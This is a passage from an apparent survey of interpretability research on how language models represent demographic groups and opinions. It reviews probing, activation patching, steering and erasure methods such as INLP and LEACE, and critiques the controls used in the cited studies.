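| Race and ideology | 0.30–0.41 | 9.2% | 0.002 |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 | 1.2% | 0.27 |

Single attention heads usually matched the survey better than the residual stream did, probably because the stream sums the output of every head and so dilutes the few that carry the signal. Head 16 in layer 11 was significantly faithful for all six combinations.

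Similar labels could produce some of this agreement without any information about opinions. "30–49" resembles "50–64" as text, and the two age groups may also hold similar views. Robbani measured the similarity of the labels with a separate small language model and found that this similarity alone correlated with the survey distances at 0.21 to 0.64. After controlling for it, head 16 still had a fidelity of 0.35 to 0.59 for five combinations. The largest drop, from 0.67 to 0.35, was for education and income, whose labels have an obvious order. For race and religion, the remaining fidelity was only 0.23, which could be due to chance (p = 0.056).

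Fidelity for the combination of race and religion also depended heavily on wording. At the best head for that combination, it was 0.16 with one description and 0.45 with another. Results were similar in Qwen3-8B and two models trained further to simulate human behaviour, where race and religion was again the only combination that failed the test against chance. A map of opinion that holds for age and party is therefore poor evidence about race.

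### Swapping an identity and patching a layer

To test whether Mistral used this information, Robbani first changed the whole identity in the prompt, so that the model answered survey questions as one group and then as another. Robbani took the model's predictions from the probabilities it gave to the answer letters. Stating the right group instead of another one brought the prediction closer to the group's real answers by about 0.004 on average, which is under 2% of the total error of about 0.37.

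This small figure is a net gain, so shifts in the wrong direction offset shifts in the right one. The error it is measured against also includes any misjudgment of how Americans in general answer a question, which makes the model wrong about every group. In one of Robbani's examples, people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 percentage points on a question, and swapping the persona moved the prediction by 1.7 points, or about 15% of the real gap.

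The percentages in the table come from a different set of questions and average 3.2%. The average was 3.9% in a version of Mistral trained to follow instructions. That version's predictions also moved in the right direction more reliably, although its total error was nearly twice as large.

Robbani used activation patching to find where in the model the identity has its effect, which swapping the prompt doesn't show. This method copies activations from one run of the model into another. Robbani ran the model on a prompt about one group and, at the token that gives the group, replaced the outputs of all 32 attention heads in layer 11 with those from a prompt about a second group. If the model uses what those heads carry, its answer should move towards the second group's survey answers.

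The answers clearly moved that way only for race and ideology, where the patch produced 42% of the effect of a full swap, even though this pair had one of the least faithful arrangements. The patch replaced race and ideology together, so ideology alone may have caused the shift. The result for age and party was suggestive but no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Education and income, whose arrangement was among the most faithful, showed no clear effect.

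Robbani's evidence that a model can leave a faithful arrangement unused is weaker than the evidence for the one clear effect. Each combination had only 12 pairs of groups, which is few for detecting small shifts. A model may also store the same information in several layers, so replacing it in one layer leaves the others to produce the original answer. Robbani did not rule this out for education and income. Six combinations are enough to show that fidelity doesn't guarantee a detectable effect, but not to estimate how closely fidelity and use are related in general.

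The prompts used to measure fidelity only described a group. When a survey question followed the description, fidelity fell from 0.67 to 0.10 for education and income and from 0.67 to 0.39 for age and party, but rose from 0.33 to 0.49 for race and religion. Some of the arrangement had therefore weakened by the time the model had to answer. Fidelity measured with the question included still did not predict which patches worked.

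Patching only the most promising head, head 16 of layer 11, did not reliably move the answers towards the truth for any of the three combinations Robbani tried. For race and religion, it moved them away from the truth and did worse than patching a random head in all 12 pairs.

Robbani ran the patching experiments only on Mistral-7B, a small model by current standards, and every survey was American. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) finds that models' opinions match or overmatch those of only a few countries and fall short for most, so an arrangement that fits Pew data might not fit a survey from elsewhere. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) compares models with Pew surveys from 2017 to 2021 and warns that some of the apparent error may be real change in opinion since then.

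### Reading opinions from activations

If a model's answers barely reflect the group in the prompt, a researcher might get better results by reading its activations instead. Jahanparast, Hong and Chang (2026), in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, trained probes to predict how 22 demographic groups answer survey questions. The probes' predictions were 52% to 66% closer to the human answers than the models' own outputs.

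Jahanparast and colleagues trace the gap to the unembedding, the model's last linear step. The information forms in the middle layers and is still there at the end, but the unembedding does not turn it into accurate answer probabilities. *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* tests this by retraining only the unembedding. In Llama-3.1-8B, this brought the outputs 62% closer to the human answers on two-option questions and 46% closer on three-option questions, nearly as large an improvement as the probes achieved.

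It is tempting to conclude that models hold detailed knowledge of each group and fail to express it. Robbani's results suggest a more modest reading. A probe on the 128 values of head 16 predicted the answers of groups it had not trained on, and its predictions were 21% to 31% closer to the survey than the model's answers. Robbani then compared the probes with a baseline that ignores the group completely and predicts the average answer of all the other groups to the same question. For age and party, the average errors were:

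| Prediction | Distance from the survey |
|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 0.300 |
| The best probe | 0.211 |
| The average of the other groups' real answers | 0.133 |

The baseline had an advantage, since it used real answers to the question being predicted. But the probes also failed to rank the groups correctly. When Robbani ordered the groups by predicted opinion on each question, the correlation with the real order was between −0.05 and 0.07 for the probes and between 0.06 and 0.11 for the model's answers. Sampling noise in the survey limited the achievable correlation to about 0.8. The probes had mostly learned how people in general answer a question, and little about how groups differ.

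This is compatible with a fidelity of 0.63, because fidelity averages the distances over hundreds of questions. Democrats and Republicans can be far apart in the activations overall, even if the activations don't show which party is more likely to support a particular water pollution policy.

The gain that Jahanparast and colleagues found could have a similar source, since they compared the predictions for each group with that group's answers, and didn't test whether they matched the differences between groups. Their interventions are better evidence of group-specific information. They found features in the attention heads that respond selectively to particular groups, and changing these features moved the outputs closer to or further from those groups' answers. This doesn't show how much the output depends on these features in an ordinary conversation, when nobody is changing them.

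A model can predict accurate totals without using group information well, because errors about individual groups can cancel out. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) gave four OpenAI models the profiles of 3,880 Czech survey respondents, including their age, education, district and interest in politics, and asked how each had voted in the 2021 parliamentary election. The combined predictions came close to the official result. The models' training data extended to at least 2023, so it may have included that result. Neruda and colleagues also asked the models for the result directly as a baseline. They report that the predictions also followed known links between demographics and voting. This is some evidence that these larger models made more use of the profiles than Mistral-7B did in Robbani's tests.

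### A name and a writing style

The probes in *It's How You Ask* identified gendered writing style (0.988) much more accurately than the gender of a sign-off name (0.717). The paper also measured how each affected a model's replies.

The study started from 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two styles. One used more hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives and words like "we". Linguists have found all of these to be more common among women. The other style was direct and used "I". In one experiment, each request also included an instruction to sign off with one of 20 common first names, half men's and half women's.

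Requests in the women-associated style received plainer and less formal replies. The difference was clearest for emails and job applications. The style of the request explained only part of the difference, so the models were not just copying their users. The gender of the name did not significantly affect the complexity of the replies or how often they contained features such as hedges.

*It's How You Ask* probed the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, but its results for replies come from GPT-4 unless the paper says otherwise. This weakens its claim that the model encodes the gender of the name and then ignores it. The same 20 names also appeared throughout the data, so the probe may have learned to recognise some of them individually. The replies did use the name, since the finished letter was supposed to end with it, but the name's gender did not affect the features the researchers measured.

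The effect of writing style doesn't show that a model inferred the user's gender, either. A hedged, chatty request could lead to a simpler reply whoever wrote it. Some of the rewritten requests were also awkward, and human raters gave those in the women-associated style an average of 3.35 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.33 for the direct ones. If the effect holds for natural requests, though, women would get plainer letters on average even from a model with no representation of gender.

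To locate the effect of style, the study replaced activations from each women-associated request with those from its direct counterpart, one layer at a time. The replacement changed Llama's next-token probabilities most in the first eight layers, which include the layer where the style probe did best. But the two requests also differed in length and wording, and swapping an early activation replaces that information too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the direction that the probe found.

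### Stereotyped answers in four languages

*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) compares probes and outputs within the same models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. It uses questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish that can lead a model to rely on a stereotype. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab on a phone, and the grandson is struggling with the app. When asked in Dutch who was uncomfortable using the phone, Llama answered "the grandfather".

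The researchers added either the correct answer or the stereotyped one to the end of each question and trained a probe to tell the two versions apart. The probe did not predict anyone's group membership. It did best in the middle layers, with an average F1 of 0.845 at layer 15 of 32 in Llama and about 0.9 in the other two models.

They then estimated how much each layer influences the answer. Their method, attribution patching, approximates how the model's preference for the correct answer would change if activations from one version of a question replaced those from another. In all three models, the estimated influence was greatest at the last layer. The probe worked best at an earlier layer, separated from the last by 53% of the model's depth in Llama, 48% in Gemma and 36% in Qwen.

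These distances are between peaks, so they don't mean that the information goes unused for half of the model. In Llama, some influence was already detectable at layer 11, before the probe reached its best score. A late peak is also partly to be expected, because the last layer feeds directly into the answer and no later step can weaken a change made there. The probe and the influence estimate used different pairs of texts too, so they may not have measured quite the same information. The safest conclusion is that the layer with the best probe score need not be the best place to intervene.

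Tumurchuluun and colleagues also switched off individual features that responded differently to stereotyped and neutral answers. This sometimes reduced measured bias and sometimes increased it, so a feature's association with stereotyped answers did not show whether the feature was promoting them. For stereotypes about disability, switching off features from autoencoders trained on English text increased bias on average in Llama and reduced it in Gemma.

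### Why information can go unused

A probe and the model's later layers can read the same activation with different weights. Suppose an activation has two values, g, which is higher when the user is a woman, and f, which is higher when the request is formal. The model sets the formality of its reply by computing

0 × g + 1 × f

A probe with weights (1, 0) recovers the user's gender perfectly, but raising g from 0 to 5 doesn't change the reply because the model multiplies g by zero. Real models rarely give a direction a weight of exactly zero, but the weight can be small enough to make the direction's effect too weak to detect.

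A model can contain information it doesn't use for several reasons. It has to keep a name available to sign a letter with it, and most first names indicate a gender. Training on many kinds of text also favours activations that keep details in case they are useful later. Some information survives even without training. Glocker and colleagues found that a probe on a network with random weights could still predict race from X-rays.

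A model can also fail to use information that its task plainly calls for. In a forum post, *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% accuracy, but the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones. So we can't assume that a hiring model that accurately represents an applicant's race would use that information, even when given a reason to, such as an instruction to check for discrimination.

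It is just as unsafe to infer from a lack of effect in one task that there is no effect in others. In the example above, the same user might next ask for a gift idea, and the model might choose between two gifts by computing 1 × g + 0 × f. The model's trained weights are the same for both requests, but the other words in the prompt affect which tokens the attention heads attend to and which neurons respond, and therefore determine which parts of the activation affect the result.

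Experiments with real models also suggest that the effect of an attribute depends on the task. The gender of a name did not affect the complexity of GPT-4's letters, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that GPT-OSS suggested dance about twice as often to users with female-sounding names. This comparison is only suggestive because the results come from different models. Within a single model, Zhang's ideological directions affected some political tasks more than others.

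Even within a single task, a result of "no effect" applies only to the outcomes measured and to effects large enough for the test to detect. A cover letter for Emily might match one for Connor in length, formality and reading level but still describe her as "supportive" and him as "ambitious".

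## Steering along a demographic direction and its side effects

Researchers can test whether a direction affects a model's replies by adding it to the activations while the model writes. In the simplest form of steering, the activation h at a chosen layer becomes

h′ = h + αv

where v is the direction, usually with a length of 1, and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the opposite way. The model then runs its remaining layers as usual on the changed activation.

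The researcher has to choose the layer, the strength, the tokens and the method for finding v. A change at the last layer directly affects the choice of the next token, while a change at an early layer may come before the model has computed the category. Activations are much longer in some models and layers than in others, so a strength of 40 can have a mild effect in one and ruin the output in another. Many researchers therefore set the strength as a fraction of the activation's length. Some change the activations at every token of the prompt and reply, others only at the last token. The direction can be a difference in means, a probe's weights, or the main axis of variation among paired differences. Marks and Tegmark's results for true and false statements suggest that this choice affects how much the output changes.

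### What a change in the output shows

If steering along a demographic direction changes the output, the direction can affect that output at that strength. This doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction, or that steering changed only the category the direction is named after.

Suppose again that an activation has two values and that the model sets the formality of its reply from the second alone. A probe can read the user's gender from the first value minus the second. The women in the researcher's sample happen to write more formally, so the mean activation for women minus the mean for men is (2, 1). Adding this difference to an activation raises the gender score by 1 but also makes the reply more formal. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the user's gender affects the formality of the reply.

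Steering too strongly can also give misleading results. If women's and men's activations usually differ by 1 along a direction, adding 20 puts the model in a state that no user would produce. Its reply may change even if ordinary differences between users never change it.

### A partisan direction from congressional tweets

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) looked for a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using 190,491 tweets that members of the US Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023. At each layer, a logistic regression probe predicted the member's party from the activation at the tweet's last token. The probe did little better than guessing at the first layers and passed an AUROC of 0.92 by layer 14. At layer 18 of 32, it reached 0.945, or 0.935 in cross-validation. The difference-in-means direction at the same layer reached only 0.715.

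Tam takes this gap as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions. But logistic regression can also do better just by cancelling out irrelevant variation.

The score may also partly reflect the probe recognising individual legislators. Tam does not mention keeping each legislator's tweets in the same fold during cross-validation. Congress has 535 voting members, so even with turnover the dataset probably holds a few hundred tweets per person. If the split was random, nearly every legislator would appear in both the training and test data, and the probe could recognise a senator by hashtags, home state or turns of phrase.

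Hai and Li's formula gives a reason to suspect this. With perfect separation, the best possible AUROC is 1 − (1 − q)²/2, where q is the share of texts with a readable cue. To reach 0.945, about two-thirds of the tweets must contain a cue, but Tam says many tweets carry no partisan signal. Cues to the author's identity could explain part of this gap.

Topic clearly contributes. Tam used sparse autoencoders to break the layer-18 activations into features, and about half of the ten with the most weight matched recognisable political themes. One responded to attacks on the administration over tax collection, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and the 30 tweets that activated it most strongly were all Republican. Another responded to voting rights, and its top 30 tweets were all Democratic. A third responded to combative language from both parties, so its high weight is harder to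 explain by party.

The date of a tweet could also matter, because the presidency changed parties twice during the period. An attack on the administration suggests a Democrat in 2018 and a Republican in 2022. A stricter test would train the probe on tweets from before 2021 and apply it to later tweets by legislators who were not in the training data, ideally comparing tweets about the same bill.

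For the steering experiments, Tam wrote 150 prompts, mostly unfinished sentences about disputed issues, and pushed the activations along the probe's direction by 15% to 30% of their length. In a separate condition, the model wrote with the direction removed. These are the five main examples:

| Prompt | Pushed left | Pushed right | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would … | Give everyone fairer and more effective care | Be a "nightmare for taxpayers", according to a Republican congressman | Be a step back for patients and doctors |
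| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would … | Raise pay for 41 million workers | Cost the average family $1,200 a year | Help low-paid workers but cost some jobs |
| Repealing Obamacare would … | Be "reckless", according to Harry Reid | Raise costs for people who are already ill | Cause a public health crisis |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be … | A "grave threat", according to Barack Obama | A power grab by Trump, though a larger court would be constitutional | A disaster for democracy |
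| Bernie Sanders represents … | The progressive wing of his party | The radical left | Vermont in the Senate |

The stance reversed on the first two prompts. On Obamacare, both versions opposed repeal and only the style changed, from a politician's quotation to a list of medical associations. The Supreme Court answers are odd, because steering left produced opposition to enlarging the court, an idea more popular among Democrats. Tam does not report how many of the 150 prompts followed each pattern, so it's unclear how often the stance moved as expected.

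The model also attributed invented quotations to real people. Tam could not trace the quotations to anything Obama or the congressman had said, and considers them more harmful than the changes of stance because readers tend to believe a claim with a named source. But the model also invented a newspaper byline when the direction was removed. A small model completing sentence fragments may often make up sources even without steering, and we can't tell how much the steering added without comparing these completions to unsteered ones or to ones steered along random directions.

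Steering also changed the answers to some prompts with no political content. Asked where to move, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. Recommendations for cars and home energy showed no clear partisan shift. Asked about the biggest challenge facing young people, the model steered right gave an answer about affordable housing and jobs that pay a living wage, which does not sound very Republican.

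Removing the direction did not reliably produce neutral text. The answer about Sanders became a plain description, but the one about Medicare for All sounded conservative and the one about Obamacare sounded liberal. Tam suggests that the model may lean left in ways spread across its weights, though that cannot explain the answer about Medicare for All. Tam's other suggestions are that partisanship may occupy more than one dimension, or that later layers may rebuild the direction after it is removed.

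Tam concludes that the model infers its users' partisanship and tailors its replies accordingly. The steering experiments don't test this, because nothing in the prompts indicated who the user was. A direct test would put a Democrat's or a Republican's messages earlier in the conversation, then check whether the later replies differ and whether removing the direction eliminates the difference.

### Country directions and random controls

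In *Geometric Representations of African Languages*, Said and Shock (2026) tested whether adding a country direction to Gemma 4 31B would make it write about that country. For each of Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa, they took 200 pairs of English sentences, one about the country's culture and one about a Western counterpart, and computed the difference in means. They added this direction at layer 24 of 60, at every token, while the model answered 40 prompts that named none of the four countries. For comparison, they also added five random directions of the same length, which Tam's experiment had not included.

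One prompt asked for the nickname of "this country's" football team. The model named Australia's without steering and England's when steered along a random direction. When steered along the Nigerian, Ghanaian, Kenyan or South African direction, it named that country's team. Overall, 68% to 89% of steered responses referred to the intended country, compared with 4% to 8% under random directions. These rates include any response that either a keyword list or an AI judge linked to the country. When both had to agree, the rates for steered responses fell to between 44% and 62%.

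Random disturbance can't explain an effect this large. The reported rates are probably somewhat high, though, because Said and Shock chose the best steering strength for each country on the same prompts they used to measure the effect. They also did not compare steering with naming the country in the prompt.

Checking a country's direction against the other three countries tests its specificity better than checking it against random directions. At a strength of 30, the Ghana direction produced Nigerian content (39.1%) about as often as Ghanaian content (38.6%). At 50, Ghanaian content was clearly more common, but 15.0% of responses were still about Nigeria. Said and Shock suggest that shared culture may be the reason. The comparison sentences may also have contributed, because both directions run from Western content to West African content and so contain whatever the two countries share.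 A similar overlap may explain why Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's race direction changed the country that a user's parents came from.

### Gender in an economic game and in replies to sexist remarks

Ma (2026), in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, steered Llama 3.1 8B on gender in the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another. The model played a male or female character aged 20 to 60. Ma varied whether the instructions framed the choice as giving or as giving and taking, and whether the players would meet afterwards. Without steering, the "give" framing and the prospect of meeting made the model more likely to transfer money. Female characters were slightly more likely than male characters to do so, but the difference could easily be due to chance (coefficient 0.211, p = 0.256).

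Ma computed a difference in means for gender, age, framing and meeting, but steered only on gender. The method first subtracts from the gender vector its overlap with the other three. It then keeps only the part that lies along the decision vector d, the difference between giving $10 and giving nothing:

added vector = α × (v·d / d·d) × d

Everything in this formula except d is a number, so steering adds a multiple of the decision vector d. Using age or framing instead would have given a vector along the same line, with a different strength. Steering also adds the same vector whether the model's character is male or female, so it should change how much everyone gives but not necessarily the gap between men and women.

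Ma tested 1,891 combinations of layer and steering strength, with 1,000 games each, and measured the gap in giving between female and male characters. The gap was statistically significant in 320 combinations (16.9%). In 315 of these, female characters were more likely to give, even when the steering was supposed to push away from "female". Steering strength had almost no correlation with the size of the gap.

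Ma's experiment gives little evidence that steering changed the effect of gender, although Ma concludes that many of the interventions substantially influenced the model's decisions. If steering did nothing and the true coefficient was the 0.211 from the unsteered games, roughly a fifth of reruns with samples of this size would be significant by chance, nearly all of them positive, which is close to what Ma found.

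Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan (2026), in *IHLC at LT-EDI 2026*, used steering to help Gemma-3-4B answer sexist statements, as part of a competition. Their direction ran from biased to inclusive wording, not from "man" to "woman". They sorted all 47 outputs into five kinds of failure by hand:

| Failure | Outputs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strays too far from the original sentence | 25 | "Girls are bad at science" becomes a claim that people of all gender identities can excel in STEM |
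| Moves to a related stereotype | 11 | "Girls are naive" becomes a claim that everyone possesses innocence and vulnerability |
| Keeps the insult | 5 | "Boys are careless" becomes a claim that everyone lacks awareness and responsibility |
| Turns into general commentary | 4 | "Women belong only in the kitchen" becomes a statement about diverse interests and autonomy |
| Breaks down | 2 | Several words run together |

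Faulting the model for the first category is harsh, since saying that anyone can excel in science is a reasonable answer to a sexist remark. The second and third are more serious because the model removed the word "boys" or "girls" but kept the insult or something close to it. It changed whom the sentence was about without rejecting the claim.

Steering may not have caused these failures. The prompts also told the model to write inclusively, and every output began with "People of all gender identities", a phrase that could easily have come from that instruction. Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan do not report what the model wrote for the same prompts without steering.

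### Measuring and forecasting side effects

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured side effects much more systematically, but for general behaviours rather than demographic categories. They listed 67 behaviours of AI assistants, such as showing empathy, giving examples and refusing risky requests, and built a difference-in-means direction for each. They steered three models along each direction that worked, at five strengths, and had another model score every reply on all 67 behaviours.

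Steering one behaviour significantly changed between a third and a half of the others. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while random directions moved scores by only about 0.007 in a small test. Much of the change followed one pattern, in which replies became either terser or more elaborate, with more examples and suggestions. If a gender direction had the same side effect, women might seem to get more or less helpful answers only because steering had changed the length and detail of the replies.

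The effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. In 18% to 26% of the pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs.

This can happen because the direction that changes a trait need not match the weights that detect it. In the earlier invented example, the gender score was the first value minus the second, and formality was the second value:

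| Direction added | Change in gender score | Change in formality |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (2, 1) | +1 | +1 |
| Formality (0, 1) | −1 | +1 |

Steering towards "woman" makes the reply more formal, but steering towards formality lowers the score for "woman". Researchers often check for side effects by computing the cosine between two directions. The cosine is the same whichever direction comes first, so it can't predict that these two effects have opposite signs. In experiments by Ong and colleagues, cosine and its variants explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A low cosine between a gender direction and a class direction is therefore weak evidence that steering on gender doesn't affect class.

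Ong and colleagues forecast side effects from ordinary, unsteered text instead. They estimated a linear map W from activations at the steering layer to activations a few layers later, and trained a probe r for each behaviour at the later layer. For a steering direction v, the predicted effect on a behaviour is

(Wv) · r

The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects averaged 0.27 to 0.39, depending on the model and the test, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the plain cosine. For the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The cosine also predicted signs fairly well, and in a matched comparison the new method's lead of one to four percentage points could have been due to chance. Knowing which behaviours are generally easy to shift predicted the size of an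 effect better than the method did.

Forecasts this rough can help an auditor decide which side effects to measure first, but they can't replace the measurements. The scores also depend on an AI judge. When a person rated 15 of the behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the two rankings met the researchers' own standard for agreement on only four.

### Do these directions track concepts or likely answers?

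Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that many directions named after concepts track which answer the model already gives a high probability. An answer basin is the set of replies that amount to the same answer, and its mass is their total probability. In the question about booking a cab, "the grandfather" and "it was Grandpa" belong to one basin. On this hypothesis, a probe for correct answers works because the correct answer's basin usually has more mass, and the probe should fail when a wrong answer's basin has more.

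To separate the two, Yu and colleagues trained probes on pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, always labelling the correct one positive. In one condition, the model gave the correct answers higher probability, and in the other it gave the wrong ones higher probability. They then used each probe to choose answers to the same new questions about science, social bias and safety. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, probes from the first condition did better than choosing the answer with the highest average token probability, and probes from the second did worse.

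Yu and colleagues trained other probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to pick the answer that was more likely under the model. On science questions, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B still chose the correct answer 78% of the time, compared with 50% for the token-probability method.

Yu and colleagues found a similar reversal when they steered Gemma-3-4B with a single vector built from correct minus wrong answers. The vector pushed the model towards whichever answer it already preferred, correct or wrong. If the model already gave a higher probability to the grandfather struggling with the phone, a vector meant to promote correct answers would tend to strengthen the stereotype.

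These results could also mean that the directions track what the model takes to be correct. If a model that prefers a wrong answer also represents that answer as correct, such a direction would reverse in the same cases. The experiments are strong evidence that the directions don't track correctness itself, but weaker evidence about whether they track the model's judgement of an answer or the probability it gives that answer. For many questions, the two may be almost the same.

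None of the experiments used labels for a person's gender, race or party, so applying the hypothesis to those labels is an extrapolation. It is most likely to apply to Chen and colleagues' reading probes, which use the activation just before the model names the user's gender. These probes may only be detecting the probabilities of "male" and "female" as the next word, which can include a tendency to answer "male" when there is no evidence either way.

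The country directions fit the hypothesis less well. Yu and colleagues predict that steering gives the largest relative gains to answers that were already likely. But steering along the four country directions produced four different football teams from the same prompt, and none was the team the model named without steering. A single ranking of answers by probability can't explain that. Directions for the content of a text may therefore work differently from directions for whether an answer is correct, safe or unbiased.

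### Controls for a steering claim

To show that a direction affects the output, researchers need at least to compare the steered outputs with unsteered outputs from the same prompts and with outputs steered along several random directions of the same length. They should report results for every strength they tried, including negative ones, and choose the final strength on separate prompts. They should also say how that strength compares with the usual distance between the groups. If a direction has the effect its name suggests, steering more strongly should generally have a larger effect until the text becomes incoherent, and steering the opposite way should reverse the effect. Ma's gender steering did not show this pattern.

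Showing that an effect is specific to one category requires harder comparisons. A researcher who steers on race could also steer along directions for class, region and formality, and check whether they change the output in the same way. Building the race direction from several wordings and testing it on people who were not in the training data would help rule out effects peculiar to one dataset.

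The side effects of steering need to be measured separately from its intended effect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), a good example, uses steering to reduce dialect bias and compares general knowledge and arithmetic with and without it. Accuracy changed by between −1.5 and +2.5 percentage points, which is within sampling error, although tests of 200 to 500 questions could miss a small loss. The human evaluation used 200 posts that had not been used to choose the layer, direction or strength.

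To show that a model normally uses a direction, researchers have to start from an ordinary cue, such as a user's name. They could change the name from Connor to Emily, measure how much the reply changes, and repeat the comparison while holding the activation's value along the gender direction fixed. If the replies then differ less, and holding random directions fixed does not have the same effect, the model was using something that lies along the gender direction.

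## Removing a demographic direction from hiring and admissions decisions

Steering pushes an activation along a direction, while erasure gives every applicant the same value along it, so that later layers cannot use that direction to tell applicants apart. If a hiring model's decisions then depend less on applicants' names, the edit has reduced a bias, and the result may also indicate what the model was using.

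### Projection, affine editing, INLP and LEACE

The simplest method is projection. Let u be a direction of length 1. An activation h has the score h·u along it, and projection subtracts that part:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

In the four invented dialogues used earlier, both activation values reflect the length of the message, and the second also reflects gender. The difference in means points along (0, 1). Dialogue B, a long message from a woman, has the activation (3, 5) and so a score of 5. Projection changes the activation to (3, 5) − 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 0).

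The second value was at least 1 in every dialogue, so (3, 0) is unlike anything the model computed. Affine editing avoids this by moving the score to b, the midpoint between the two groups' average scores:

h′ = h − (h·u − b)u

Women average 4 along this direction and men average 2, so b is 3. B then becomes (3, 5) − (5 − 3) × (0, 1) = (3, 3).

The choice of direction matters too. Logistic regression found (−1, 1) for these dialogues. Projecting that out leaves the women with an average of (3, 3) and the men with (2, 2), so a new probe can still do better than guessing. INLP (iterative nullspace projection) therefore keeps training probes and projecting out their directions until a new probe does no better than always naming the largest group. Here a second round would turn every activation into (0, 0), which erases message length along with gender.

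*LEACE* (2023) introduces a method of the same name, short for least-squares concept erasure, that needs no repetition. It rests on a proof that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all groups have the same average activation. LEACE makes the smallest average squared change that achieves this:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that separates the groups, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

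| Dialogue | Original | Projection along (0, 1) | Affine editing along (0, 1) | One round of INLP | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, short, woman | (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (1, 3) | (2, 2) | (1, 2) |
| B, long, woman | (3, 5) | (3, 0) | (3, 3) | (4, 4) | (3, 4) |
| C, short, man | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 3) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| D, long, man | (3, 3) | (3, 0) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (3, 4) |

After LEACE, the two short messages are identical and so are the two long ones, and both values still reflect length.

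### Removal as a test of use

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure to test whether a model relies on a property. If it does, removing the property should make the model worse at its task. They applied INLP to BERT's last layer and measured how well the model still predicted words.

Removing information about detailed parts of speech cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. INLP had to remove 585 of the activation's 768 dimensions to do this. Removing that many would damage almost any model, so the researchers also removed 585 random directions, which cut accuracy only to 56.5%. A probe on BERT's last layer could detect the start of a phrase 85% of the time, but removing that information left word prediction unchanged.

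A second control tested whether INLP had removed more than its target. Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back to the model and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for parts of speech but only 73.8% for grammatical relations between words, so erasing those relations had also removed other information. This is a serious risk with demographic categories because they have many correlates, as Kumar and colleagues found when they removed race from a sentiment classifier.

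Erasure can also leave demographic information behind. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed making word embeddings fairer by setting the gender score of words like "nurse" to zero. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) sorted the edited embeddings of 1,000 words into two clusters by similarity. Before the edit, 500 of these words had leaned most towards "she" and 500 had leaned most towards "he". The clusters matched the original leanings of 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 edited words recovered the leanings of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy.

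After the gender direction was removed from word embeddings, "nurse" no longer had a gender score, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Removing a direction built from pairs such as "she" and "he" doesn't guarantee that stereotypically female and male words will have the same average embedding. Even equal averages would only prevent linear classifiers from telling the two groups apart, and a language model's later layers are nonlinear, so they could still distinguish them.

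Removing a direction that controls a model's choice of pronouns may not reduce its bias. Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, searched GPT-J for the direction that best switched the model's predictions between "his" and "her" when activations along it were swapped between two sentences. Removing that direction did not consistently reduce the model's bias on gender benchmarks.

### Race subspaces in two small models

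Nguyen and Tan (2025) tested erasure on admissions and hiring decisions in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They prompted Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B with short invented profiles and asked for a yes-or-no answer. Each admissions profile listed a university, a grade average, the number of clubs and recommendation letters, and a name typical of White, Black, Latino or Asian people. Each hiring profile listed a role, years of experience, a degree and referrals.

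Gemma admitted applicants with White names about 15 percentage points more often than those with Black names. LLaMA hired applicants with Asian names over 25 points more often than those with White names. The abstract's figures of 26% and 60% appear to be relative differences.

Nguyen and Tan measured bias by giving each set of qualifications a name from each of the four groups and taking the standard deviation of the four decisions. They averaged this over profiles and multiplied by 100, which gives a score from 0 to 50. Gemma scored 13.5 for admissions, which implies that the decision depended on the name in roughly 27% to 31% of profiles. Some of this may be due to the individual names rather than race, because the score counts any difference among the four decisions.

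A model can score 0 by rejecting everyone, so a score of 0 isn't necessarily good. Several instructions against bias had this effect on Gemma, while a plain request not to discriminate raised its score to 19.6.

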